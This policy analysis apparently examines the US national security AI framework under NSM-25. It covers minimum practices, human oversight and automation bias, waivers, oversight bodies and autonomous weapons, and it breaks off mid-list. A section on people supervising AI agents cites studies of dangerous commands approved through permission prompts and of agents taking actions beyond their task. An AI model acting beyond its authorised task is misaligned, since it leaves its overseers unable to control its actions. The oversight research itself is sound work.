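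A border agency's department could, for example, have classed every tool that scores travellers as high-impact, even if the score was one input among many. Nobody would then have had to argue about how much influence the score had. If the category revealed a secret capability, the department could have placed it in the classified annex, where travellers and their lawyers would not see it.

No department is publicly known to have issued a list under this provision. The Department of Homeland Security came closest in January 2025 with a directive that prohibited six kinds of AI use. According to CDO Magazine, the directive covered the department's intelligence offices and national security systems. FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* describes it as replacing a policy statement from August 2023 but does not connect it with the framework.

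One of the six prohibitions barred staff from relying on AI outputs as the sole basis for law enforcement or civil enforcement actions, so an officer could not have detained the traveller because of the score alone. Another barred decisions based on "unlawful or improper consideration" of predictions about future behaviour. A terrorism score is such a prediction, but the department could have argued that it used the score lawfully and properly.

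Soon after the release of NSM-25, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office said it was developing department-wide guidance on the minimum practices. This guidance would have covered how staff handled high-impact AI rather than adding to the list of high-impact uses. For the intelligence agencies, ODNI's directive *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allowed their joint Chief AI Officer to add restrictions on use, but its policy section added no categories.

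Departments without public lists may still have complied. The framework set no deadline for additions, and a department that saw no need for any had nothing to publish. Others may have put their additions in classified annexes. The White House ended the framework in June 2026 with NSPM-11, whose public text has no high-impact list for departments to add to.

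## What human oversight required in practice

Most of the framework's twelve minimum practices covered supporting work, such as testing an AI system, training its operators and reviewing its performance. Only one, the vaguest of the twelve, dealt directly with a person's part in the system's decisions. The practices applied to both new high-impact AI systems and those already in use.

The border agency's tool, which scores air travellers and passes the fifty highest scores each day to an analyst, would have needed all twelve. The table lists them in rough order of use. The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* did not specify staff, money or hours for any of them, so the middle column contains estimates.

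| Practice | What it would have taken | What it would have produced |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and impact assessment | Staff time, and information from the vendor about its data | A document weighing the tool's benefits against its risks and the alternatives |
| Realistic testing | Past traveller records, or a limited trial | Evidence of whether the tool picks out the right people |
| Independent evaluation | A reviewer who had not helped to develop the tool | An evaluation that the AI governance board could read |
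| Bias checks | Error rates for different demographic groups | Known disparities, and changes to reduce them |
| Operator training and assessment | Analysts' time, and a course on this tool | Analysts who know how the tool tends to fail |
| Action against overreliance | Training and changes to working methods | Procedures that stop analysts from simply accepting a score |
| Human consideration and/or oversight | Analysts' and supervisors' time | Someone answerable for each decision, and a route for hard cases |
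| Reporting channels | A contact point, and protection for staff who use it | Reports of odd scores or improper searches |
| Monitoring | Regular tests and records of outcomes | Current performance figures for the analysts |
| Periodic human review | Officials' time, at intervals the agency chose | A judgement on whether the tool still suits the job |
| Mitigation of new risks | Engineers' time, or a change in procedure | Fixes for problems found after launch |
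| Senior approval | Leaders' attention | A decision on the riskiest uses |

### When an agency had to stop

Two of the practices, the impact assessment and testing, stated when an agency should not use an AI tool. Under the impact assessment, the agency should not use the tool if its benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks. The assessment also had to compare the tool with other ways of doing the job, so the agency would have needed some reason to think that scoring travellers worked better than, for example, more watchlist checks. Testing had to confirm that the tool worked as intended and that its risks would be under control.

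Both conditions used "should not", although the framework used "shall" and "must" elsewhere. An agency that skipped the testing would have broken a clear order, but one that did the testing, got poor results and went ahead could have argued a little more easily that it had not, especially as the framework set no pass mark. Testing would also have been hard in this case because terrorists are rare among air travellers. The agency might have had only a few dozen confirmed cases, and a tool that recognised those could still have missed an attacker with a different background.

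The framework had no equivalent condition after the tool's launch. If monitoring showed that the scores had become less accurate, the agency had to mitigate the new risk "as appropriate". That could mean switching the tool off, but the text did not specify this.

Two duties applied only "to the extent practicable." The first was to assess and document the quality of the data behind the tool, though if the vendor would not share its training data, the agency still had to get an adequate description of it. The second was the entire independent evaluation. An agency could have skipped it by arguing that only the developers had the clearances to examine a highly secret tool.

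The evaluator also did not have to be very independent. Anyone "not directly involved in the system's development" qualified, which could include a colleague from the office that had asked for the tool. The framework suggested the Chief AI Officer, whose job included promoting AI. The governance board had to have access to the evaluation, but the framework did not require the board's approval to use the tool.

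The threshold for senior approval was unclear. Agencies needed a process for referring uses to their leaders if the uses posed "significant degrees" of the risks the framework listed, or could damage the country's reputation or foreign policy. But a use counted as high-impact because it could create significant risks, so read literally, the rule might have required agencies to refer almost every high-impact use. Agencies would more likely have referred only a few cases that they judged sensitive.

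### "Consideration and/or oversight"

The central clause required agencies to ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight of AI-based decisions or actions", so either consideration or oversight was enough. "Consideration" suggests that a person thinks about a particular case, but "oversight" can also mean monitoring the system as a whole.

Besides a person in or on the loop, the clause could arguably allow a third arrangement, "over the loop", in which people set a system's objectives and review its overall performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that people can oversee many decisions this way but detect harm to individuals late. At the border, an official who reads monthly statistics on the scores might learn in March that the agency had wrongly turned people away in February. The word "appropriate" in the clause would have made this arrangement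 hard to defend for a tool that helps classify people as terrorists, but the agency decided what was appropriate.

It is also unclear whether the clause covered the travellers outside the daily fifty, whom no analyst considers. If leaving them out counts as an "AI-based decision", the agency needed some oversight of it, such as checking a random sample of low scores. Otherwise, the agency could have complied fully without anyone looking for the attackers the tool had missed.

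The clause left out three things that determine whether a review is useful. It did not require a person to approve each output. It set no minimum review time, and an analyst who handles fifty files in an eight-hour day has just under ten minutes for each. It also did not specify what the reviewer must be able to see. An analyst who sees a name and a score of 94, but not the bookings and records behind the score, has no basis for disagreeing with it.

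Users of AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks on their own, already have this problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving such agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval request showed the command the agent would run but not what the command would do to the files.

The clause was firmer about accountability, which had to be "clear". But a clearly accountable person may have had little control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a stricter standard, in which a system's behaviour must be traceable to a human who understood and could influence it. An analyst who had only a score and ten minutes to review it would not meet that standard, but could still be blamed for a wrongful classification. The required escalation process would have helped, since an unsure analyst could at least pass the file to a supervisor.

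The framework was not unusual in this. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) similarly criticize current legislation, including the European Union's AI Act, for relying on human supervision without defining adequate supervision.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

Human review protects a traveller only if the reviewer notices when the tool is wrong. The framework acknowledges that reviewers may miss the tool's errors. Its practice on overreliance mentions "automation bias", people's tendency to defer to a machine's advice even when there is evidence against it.

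*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an early experiment on automation bias in a national security setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Each person had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten aircraft, with some features hidden. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right.

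Participants switched in 23% of the rounds in which they got advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. These figures measure reliance rather than error, because switching was sometimes the right choice. The study compared different people and did not test the effect of training, but its results raise the possibility that a short introduction to AI makes an operator more deferential than no training.

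Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, surveyed in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could verify the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

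The results are encouraging for the framework's reliance on training, but the study did not test training itself. Cadets differ from other young people in many ways besides their training, and fewer than half of those invited took part. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", though he thought the results showed that training could work.

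The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would be a large problem in the opposite direction, but that figure is probably too high. The totals suggest that it includes rounds in which participants had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

Both experiments may understate overreliance at the border. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, lists among the techniques that reduce overreliance. A border analyst sees the score first, because a high score is the reason for opening the file. The experiments also could not measure what happens when a system fails to raise an alarm, which is how a dangerous traveller with a low score would get through.

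Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser, human or AI, had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-placed trust, and in general a tested tool deserves more trust. But an analyst who knows that the scoring tool passed the framework's tests will probably also question it less when it is wrong.

### Experts and border checks

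Experiments on face matching are closer to border work. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 94, 78 and 75 participants, all students or online volunteers, who judged whether two photographs showed the same person. A face-recognition model that was right about 93% of the time advised them. The advice improved their results overall, but in the first experiment they did worse with wrong advice than with none.

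On average, people using the AI did not do better than the AI alone, although some individuals did. In the third experiment, the researchers added a rating of how similar the two faces were, which resembles the border tool's score. The rating made participants more certain of their decisions but did not help them dismiss wrong advice. Kokje and colleagues calculate that even a 2% error rate at London's Heathrow Airport would mean about 4,700 falsely identified passengers a day.

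Professional experience does not reliably prevent errors in face matching. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) found that Australian passport officers accepted 14% of fraudulent photographs, and that their accuracy was unrelated to length of service or training. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on the lists of possible matches that face recognition software produces. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students.

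*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a more dramatic result from medicine. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong. The radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which built up their trust, and the suggestions were then wrong in 12 of the 40 main cases, so these percentages do not carry over directly to a real hospital or border post.

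Teachers showed a similar tendency. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark, telling them that either a person or an AI had given it. The more than 1,300 teachers in the study were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark if they thought it came from an AI, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. A high terrorism score is loosely analogous to a harsh mark.

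Other research finds that people often disregard AI advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a laboratory study in which advice changed people's predictions in only 7% of cases, and several studies of real decisions in which people often overrode the AI. The review also suggests that some overrides may reflect racial bias.

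In a military example from 1988, the American warship *USS Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

People do not always defer to machines. The more consistent finding is that they are poor at telling good advice from bad, and whether they trust it too much or too little depends on the setting. The border tool could lead analysts to make either mistake. Almost all of the fifty people it flagged each day would be innocent, so analysts might get used to false alarms and clear people too readily. But they might class too many people as threats if they cannot see why a score is high and fear being responsible for letting an attacker in.

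### People supervising AI agents

The newest evidence concerns people who supervise AI agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of permission requests in the company's AI programming tool, where a person approves commands before the AI runs them. During a coding session, 1,053 paid testers each received one request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in the session and about 5% when it came after fifty or more requests.

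Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most human approvals with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, with none of their own files at risk. Even so, the decline over a session is a concern for an analyst who reviews fifty files a day. A traveller's file takes longer to read than a line of code, which may help the analyst stay alert, but the analyst repeats the work every day.

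Letting people choose in advance which actions need their approval does not necessarily help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested letting users write rules for when an agent had to ask them. The agents carried out 148 actions that exceeded their task, and users had personally approved 133 of them.

Anthropic's records of ordinary use suggest that people pay more attention to larger requests. Users approved 97% of requests to run individual commands but rejected 39% of the AI's plans for whole tasks. The contrast is only suggestive, because most of the commands were probably harmless and people may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous.

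Some companies want to send fewer decisions to people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. EINSTEIN Consortium's *Man vs Machine* (2026), from a European border-security project, similarly concludes that human examiners add most to passport checks when the algorithm's result is uncertain. The framework's flexible clause would have allowed this approach, but nobody would then review the cases in which the algorithm gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

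### Which practices the evidence supports

The evidence for assessing operators is clearer than the evidence for training them. White, Kemp and colleagues found that accuracy varied very widely between passport officers, and that some were highly accurate. Under the framework, agencies were to "train and assess" operators, and an agency would probably have gained more by using the assessment to choose its analysts than by sending everyone on the same course.

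Warning people about an AI's errors helps somewhat. Vicente and Matute ran three experiments in which people sorted images of fictitious tissue samples with the help of a biased AI. Participants followed fewer wrong suggestions when they read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than when they read that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning also led people to pick up less of the AI's bias. But in the third experiment, people who had the AI's help made more errors than people working alone, even after a warning. These results modestly support the framework's rule that training must cover a tool's limitations and expected failures.

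Explanations are a less certain remedy. Vicente and Matute describe mixed results, with some studies finding that explanations increase overreliance. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, a note that a traveller's score is high because of a particular flight would be easy to check, unlike a note that the score reflects "travel patterns".

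The practice on overreliance was broad enough to include changes to how analysts worked. An agency could have had them judge a file before seeing its score, or added some low-scoring files to the queue so that they would not take a file's presence there as a sign of guilt. But the framework did not require any particular change, and an agency could probably have complied with an annual slide presentation. The EU's AI Act is narrower on this point. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises it for requiring AI providers to enable awareness of the bias while doing too little about design and context as causes.

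Realistic testing has a similar gap. The framework required agencies to test "the AI system", but White, Dunn and colleagues warn that tests of an algorithm leave out the errors of the people who use it. The agency could have learned much more by also testing the analysts as they used the tool.

The monitoring practice gave the agency a reason to test its analysts, because agencies had to check regularly whether their measures against risk were sufficient, and review by an analyst was one of those measures. Anthropic's method would have suited this well. The agency could have added a few invented files with misleading scores to the queue and counted how many the analysts caught. The framework allowed such a test but did not specifically require it, and no agency is publicly known to have run one.

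### The cost in speed

The main argument against such safeguards is that they slow operations down. If the agency doubled the time for each traveller's file to twenty minutes, it would need a second analyst or have to halve the number of cases. Military users often adopt AI to save time. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US forces in the war against Iran used it to get information to commanders in minutes rather than hours or days. Anthropic says that business customers who adopted its automatic mode complete about 25% more code changes, though customers who chose the mode may differ from others. The framework partly allowed for this concern by letting a Chief AI Officer waive a practice that would unacceptably impede critical operations.

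The usual reply is that most of the work happens before anyone uses the tool. The impact assessment, testing, independent evaluation, bias checks and training would not have added any time to handling a traveller's file. Monitoring and periodic reviews can run alongside operations. Of the twelve practices, only human consideration of individual cases, escalation and perhaps some of the measures against overreliance take time when a decision is made.

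This reply is right about the moment of use, but early assessment also delays the tool's introduction, and a threat may be too urgent to allow time for a trial. The delay can recur, because a vendor may update its model every few months and an old test is weak evidence about a new version. A delay of some weeks seems reasonable for a tool that will process travellers for years, but it is harder to justify for software that a unit needs during a crisis.

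The reply also does not resolve the problems with reviewing individual cases, the part of oversight that takes time and has the weakest evidence behind it. Testing can show that a tool wrongly flags one traveller in a thousand, but not which one. To identify that traveller, the agency still needs a person with enough time and information to disagree with the score, and the framework did not guarantee that reviewers would have either.

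## Waivers, Chief AI Officers and who checks them

An agency that did not want to follow one of the twelve minimum practices for a high-impact tool could ask its Chief AI Officer for a waiver. The officer could waive "one or more" practices, with no limit on the number, for a specific AI application for up to a year.

The waiver clause in the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* did not cover prohibited uses. If an officer had waived the testing practice for software that estimates civilian casualties, untested estimates would still have been prohibited, because the prohibition had its own testing condition. It is less clear whether the clause covered the four extra safeguards for federal employees, which the framework called both "practices" and "procedural safeguards". Waivers of weapons reviews under Directive 3000.09 and waivers for vendors under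 NSPM-11 are separate procedures.

### A waiver for the traveller-scoring tool

Suppose the border agency learns on 2 June 2025 that a terrorist group plans to send attackers to the United States on commercial flights within weeks. The traveller-scoring tool has passed the agency's own tests, but a reviewer from outside the development team would need three months to evaluate it. The agency asks its Chief AI Officer to waive the independent evaluation so it can start using the tool at once.

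The officer first needed a risk assessment specific to this tool and this use. A general complaint that evaluations take too long would not have been enough. The assessment might have covered how many innocent travellers the tool flagged in the agency's tests, and whether analysts could catch the errors that an evaluator would otherwise have found.

The Chief AI Officer also had to consult the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers "or other relevant agency officials". A civil liberties officer could object to the waiver but not block it. Read literally, the "or" allowed the Chief AI Officer to consult someone else instead, such as the border programme's own lawyer.

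The officer then had to determine in writing that carrying out the evaluation would do at least one of the following:

- **Increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety.** The evaluator might need a copy of millions of travellers' booking records, which someone could then leak or steal.
- **Create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations.** Attackers might arrive during the three months that the evaluation takes.
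- **Create exceptionally grave damage to national security.** The evaluator might have to learn the identity of an informant whose reports feed into the scores.

The agency in the example would have cited the delay to justify a waiver. The framework did not define "unacceptable" or "critical", and a border agency could call most of its work critical. The privacy ground was also fairly loose. The civilian rules in M-24-10 allowed a waiver if a practice would increase risks to safety or rights "overall". The framework omitted that word, so an officer could arguably cite a small risk to privacy even if the evaluation would have made travellers safer on balance. The national security ground was much narrower, since "exceptionally grave damage" is the government's test for classifying information as Top Secret.

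All three grounds concern the harm the evaluation would do. The officer did not have to find that the tool was safe enough without the evaluation. The risk assessment would presumably have covered this, but the framework set no level of risk at which the officer had to refuse a waiver.

After granting the waiver, the officer had to tell the agency's leadership immediately. Within three days, by 5 June, the officer also had to send the department head and the national security adviser a report with the waiver's scope, justification and supporting evidence. Neither had to approve the waiver, so the agency could have started using the tool on 2 June. The department head could presumably have ordered the officer to withdraw the waiver, but the framework gave the adviser no power to overrule it.

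The officer could revoke the waiver at any time, and had to reassess it if conditions changed significantly, for example if the vendor replaced the model or the agency started scoring passengers on domestic flights. If not revoked or renewed, the waiver would have expired by June 2026. The officer had to review all waivers every year and could renew them any number of times. An agency could therefore have adopted a tool in an emergency and used it for years without an independent evaluation. But urgency would have been a weak argument by the first renewal, because the agency would have had a year to complete a three-month evaluation.

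The agency might not have needed a waiver. It could have decided that a three-month evaluation was not practicable, or that the tool was not high-impact, without having to report either decision to the national security adviser. A low number of waivers would therefore have been weak evidence that agencies were following the practices.

### One official with two jobs

NSM-25 required every covered agency to have a Chief AI Officer with primary responsibility for both promoting AI and managing its risks. The officer had to remove barriers to AI use and advocate for its benefits inside the agency and, where appropriate, in public. The same officer had to oversee compliance with the framework, keep the inventory of high-impact uses, and set up controls so that the agency used only compliant AI.

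The Chief AI Officer had a great deal of influence over the traveller-scoring tool. The officer might have encouraged the agency to adopt it. The framework named the officer as a possible independent evaluator, so the officer could have either evaluated the tool or waived the evaluation. The officer or a designated official also chaired the AI governance board.

The board was a partial check on the Chief AI Officer. It brought in senior officials from other parts of the agency, including those responsible for privacy and civil liberties, and had to meet often enough to monitor continually whether AI was working as intended. But the framework gave it no vote on waivers, and it also had to promote AI by removing barriers to its use where appropriate. At large civilian agencies, M-24-10 made the deputy secretary chair of the equivalent board and the Chief AI Officer vice-chair. A department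 could have used one board for both sets of rules, but the deputy secretary could have remained chair only if the Chief AI Officer agreed to designate them.

The conflict of interest would probably have favoured granting waivers. An officer would have heard from the border agency straight away after refusing a waiver, but might never have learned of any harm from granting one, because travellers wrongly turned away would not have known about the score, and the evaluation that might have exposed the problem would not have happened.

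Separate watchdogs can be independent but powerless. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center wrote in Just Security that the Department of Homeland Security's privacy and civil rights offices had been unable to stop racial and religious profiling, or intelligence reports on journalists, because they had weak authority and lacked support from leadership. A Chief AI Officer who helps decide which tools the agency buys is harder to ignore. A single officer also cannot blame a colleague for a bad waiver, and the framework barred the officer from delegating the decision to a subordinate. An official whose only job was to prevent harm might have refused too many waivers, since that official would get no credit for a tool that worked.

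These are good reasons to make one person responsible for both adoption and compliance, but weaker reasons to let that person grant exceptions alone. The framework could have kept a single accountable officer and still required the civil liberties officer to agree to each waiver. If that was too slow for an emergency, the framework could have let the waiver take effect at once and lapse after thirty days unless the department head confirmed it.

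### What others would have learned

Several other people would have received information about the waiver or the tool. Most of them worked in the executive branch, as the table shows.

| Check | Who received the information | What the public would have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Report on each waiver | Agency leadership, department head and national security adviser | Nothing |
| Annual inventory of high-impact uses | National security adviser | Nothing |
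| Annual waiver count | The public | The total number of waivers and the number still active |
| Privacy officers' reports under section 803 of the 9/11 Commission Act | Agency head, Congress and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | An unclassified version |
| Annual report by the agency's oversight officials | At least the agency head | As much as secrecy and the law allowed |
| Whistleblowers' complaints | The agency's oversight officials | Nothing, unless a later report mentioned them |

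The inventory would have described each high-impact tool for the national security adviser, including its purpose, expected benefits and risks, and how the agency was managing those risks. It had to include tools operating under waivers. But its completeness would have depended on what each office reported. The Brennan Center noted in 2024 that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had found the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory incomplete that February. Outsiders could compare that inventory, which was compiled under the civilian rules, with contracts and news reports. They could not have done this with an inventory that went only to the White House.

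Readers would have learned very little from the public waiver count. If the border agency's department had reported seven waivers, five of them active, a reader would not have known that one concerned air travellers, or that it allowed the agency to skip an independent evaluation. The department might not have had to publish the count at all. The Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence had to publish theirs, but other department heads had to do so only "as appropriate". The Director of National Intelligence could also have published one total for all eighteen organisations of the Intelligence Community.

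Section 803 offered more oversight because it requires privacy and civil liberties officers in the main security departments to report on their work to Congress as well as to their superiors. The framework told these officers to include every waiver in their annual reporting, with its scope, justification and supporting evidence, as far as protecting sources and methods allowed. This partly answers an objection by Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, who wrote in Just Security that NSM-25 did not require agencies to report anything to Congress. Under the framework, Congress should have learned about the traveller-scoring waiver, though possibly many months after the agency started using the tool.

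Patel was less hopeful about these reports. She wrote that they had often been "sanitized", perhaps because agency leaders vetted them, and that too broad a reading of the exception for sources and methods could remove still more. If the border agency argued that any description of the tool would help terrorists avoid a high score, the public version might have contained nothing useful about the waiver.

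The oversight officials had some independence within their agencies. They reported directly to the agency's head or principal deputy, and department heads had to give them enough information, expertise, training and money to do the work. But the framework directed agencies only to consider assigning them the most useful tasks, such as recording and reporting misuse of AI.

The framework also required a way for staff to report concerns to the oversight officials, and protections for those who did. An analyst could report, for example, that the tool gave high scores to people with Muslim names. The framework encouraged officials to work confidentially so that staff would not fear reprisals, but added that confidentiality "shall not extend to significant misconduct", including violations of law. This exception was presumably meant to stop officials from keeping serious wrongdoing secret, but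 it gave an analyst with a very serious allegation less assurance of confidentiality than one with a minor complaint. Separate laws let intelligence employees take some urgent concerns to an inspector general and then to Congress.

### What agencies published

No department is publicly known to have published a waiver count under the framework, and no inventory of high-impact uses is publicly known either. The framework did not require agencies to publish their inventories, so their absence is unsurprising. The missing waiver counts are harder to interpret because there was time for only about one annual count, and the framework set no date for the first. Agencies had no need for waivers until the minimum practices took effect on 22 April 2025, and Trump ended the framework just over thirteen months later.

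The Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) comes closest to a count of waivers. The department reported that its Chief AI Officer had no waivers to report and did not plan to issue any "at present". It also said that the law exempted it from the public inventory of AI uses, but that it was building an internal one. The waiver statement concerned the civilian rules, however, and came months before the framework's own practices took effect. Still, it suggests that the department saw no harm in telling the public how many waivers it had.

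The CIA continued its section 803 reporting, and its privacy office published the *803 Report* (2026) in April 2026. The report covers all of 2025, and the minimum practices were in force for about eight months of that year. The CIA should have reported any waiver it granted in that period, but because of the exception for sources and methods, a public report that mentions no waivers would not prove that the CIA granted none.

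After OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still directed civilian agencies, with limited exceptions, to inventory their AI uses and provide information about their waivers.

### The self-policing objection

The ACLU's complaint that agencies would police themselves was widely shared. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, made the same criticism on the day of the release (Miller, 2024, *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups*). Brianna Rosen, a former member of the National Security Council staff, told Just Security that it would be a problem if the intelligence agencies both oversaw waivers and were "grading [their] own homework". She wanted a mandatory external oversight board, and thought whistleblower protections were encouraging but no substitute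 for one.

The need for secrecy is an argument for withholding the reasons for a waiver from the public, but not from everyone outside the agency. If the border agency published its reasons, it might tell a terrorist group that nobody outside the development team had tested the tool, and roughly when the agency had started using it. Members of the congressional intelligence committees and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, however, can see classified information.

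Deeks argued that officials who work in secret have a special need to justify their decisions to people who are not closely involved. If outsiders knew that officials had to do this, she wrote, they could be more confident that the government's use of AI was lawful, effective and accountable. She proposed that the National Security Council lead cross-agency reviews of high-impact operations, similar to those reportedly used for targeted killings and offensive cyber operations, and that agencies have to meet a high bar to avoid review. Reviewing every high-impact use would have been slow, since the category ranged from terrorist watchlists to some medical tools. Reviewing only waivers would have been more practical. The decision would still have stayed inside the executive branch, but the border agency would have had to persuade officials who did not work for it.

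Congress could also have asked for the waivers and inventories without waiting for a section 803 report. The framework did not require agencies to share them with Congress unprompted, so a committee would first have had to be interested enough to ask.

### The outside checks in 2025 and 2026

Patel suggested that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could provide outside scrutiny, and noted in October 2024 that it was already examining AI in national security. Congress created the board to check that counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties, so a tool for finding terrorists among air travellers would have been well within its remit. The board normally has five members and needs three for a quorum.

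The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lost its quorum in January 2025, three months after the framework's release, when Trump removed its three Democratic members. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that their removal was illegal, as reported in Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The D.C. Circuit (2025) then suspended the ruling while the government appealed.

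The appeals court later put the case on hold because the Supreme Court had agreed to hear a similar dispute, *Trump v. Slaughter* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies (Law360, *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*). LeBlanc and Felten are therefore unlikely to return to the board. The appeal was still pending in November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with them.

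The board's staff still published a report in April 2026 on Section 702, a law that lets the government collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. The report largely praised the law. By then the board's only member was Beth Williams, a Republican who had served in the Justice Department in Trump's first term. Kia Hamadanchy of the ACLU dismissed the report as the work of "a single member hostile to civil liberties concerns", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A spokesperson for the board replied that its staff reports followed rules the board had adopted in October 2024, when it still had a quorum.

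Under those rules, the staff could still have examined the traveller-scoring tool. But without a quorum, the board could not conduct its normal oversight business, and a favourable report would have carried less weight than one from a full board with members of both parties.

Inspectors general are another check on agencies. They work inside departments, but the law gives them some independence and they report to Congress as well as to their department heads. The framework did not mention them, but it left existing oversight powers in place, so an inspector general could have audited a waiver.

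Trump dismissed several inspectors general in January 2025, including the Defense Department's, according to *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings* (Shane, 2025). *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that he had fired nearly 20 by June 2026 and that his administration had put a hold on funding for the inspectors general's joint council in 2025.

Whistleblowers may also have become more cautious. In October 2025, good-government groups and lawmakers from both parties warned that moves by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and OMB director Russell Vought would discourage people from reporting wrongdoing, according to *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025). Their warning was a prediction, not a measured effect.

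The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies the federal workforce, found that the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department had shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024. Inspectors general were also producing fewer oversight reports, according to Newhouse (2026), *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*. These figures cover all of their work, so they do not show whether any office dropped an audit of AI. But the framework never required an inspector general to look at a waiver, so a smaller staff would have had to weigh an audit of the traveller-scoring tool against all its other work.

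## Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* dealt with autonomous weapons in one sentence, at the end of its list of high-impact activities. That sentence left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to Directive 3000.09 "and successor or related policies". The Defense Department wrote that directive, and its officials review the weapons. The department could change the rules without going to the Deputies Committee, which controlled the rest of the framework.

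The sentence did not make clear whether the directive replaced the twelve minimum practices or applied on top of them. The sentence's position suggests that the directive replaced them. If so, the department did not have to put a missile's targeting software through the framework's impact assessment or list it in the inventory for the national security adviser. The prohibitions had their own heading and made no exception for weapons, so a drone that estimated civilian casualties before striking would have had to meet the conditions of the prohibition covering such estimates as well as the directive's.

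Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber weapons, mines and unarmed vehicles, so code that rewrites itself inside an enemy network remained on the framework's high-impact list. The directive also applies only to weapon systems, which leaves out most software that just recommends targets to people.

The framework also included a rule that the armed forces' use of AI "shall adhere" to the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration, which the United States announced on 9 November 2023, is a non-binding statement by governments. Its measures largely match the department's existing policy, including legal reviews, senior oversight of weapons, realistic testing and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The framework turned these promises to other countries into an order to US agencies, and that order ended with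 the framework in June 2026. NSPM-11 does not mention the declaration, so it did not withdraw the United States from it.

### Who selects the target

The latest public version of the directive is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. It classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target:

- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
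- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects its own targets, but its operators can step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.
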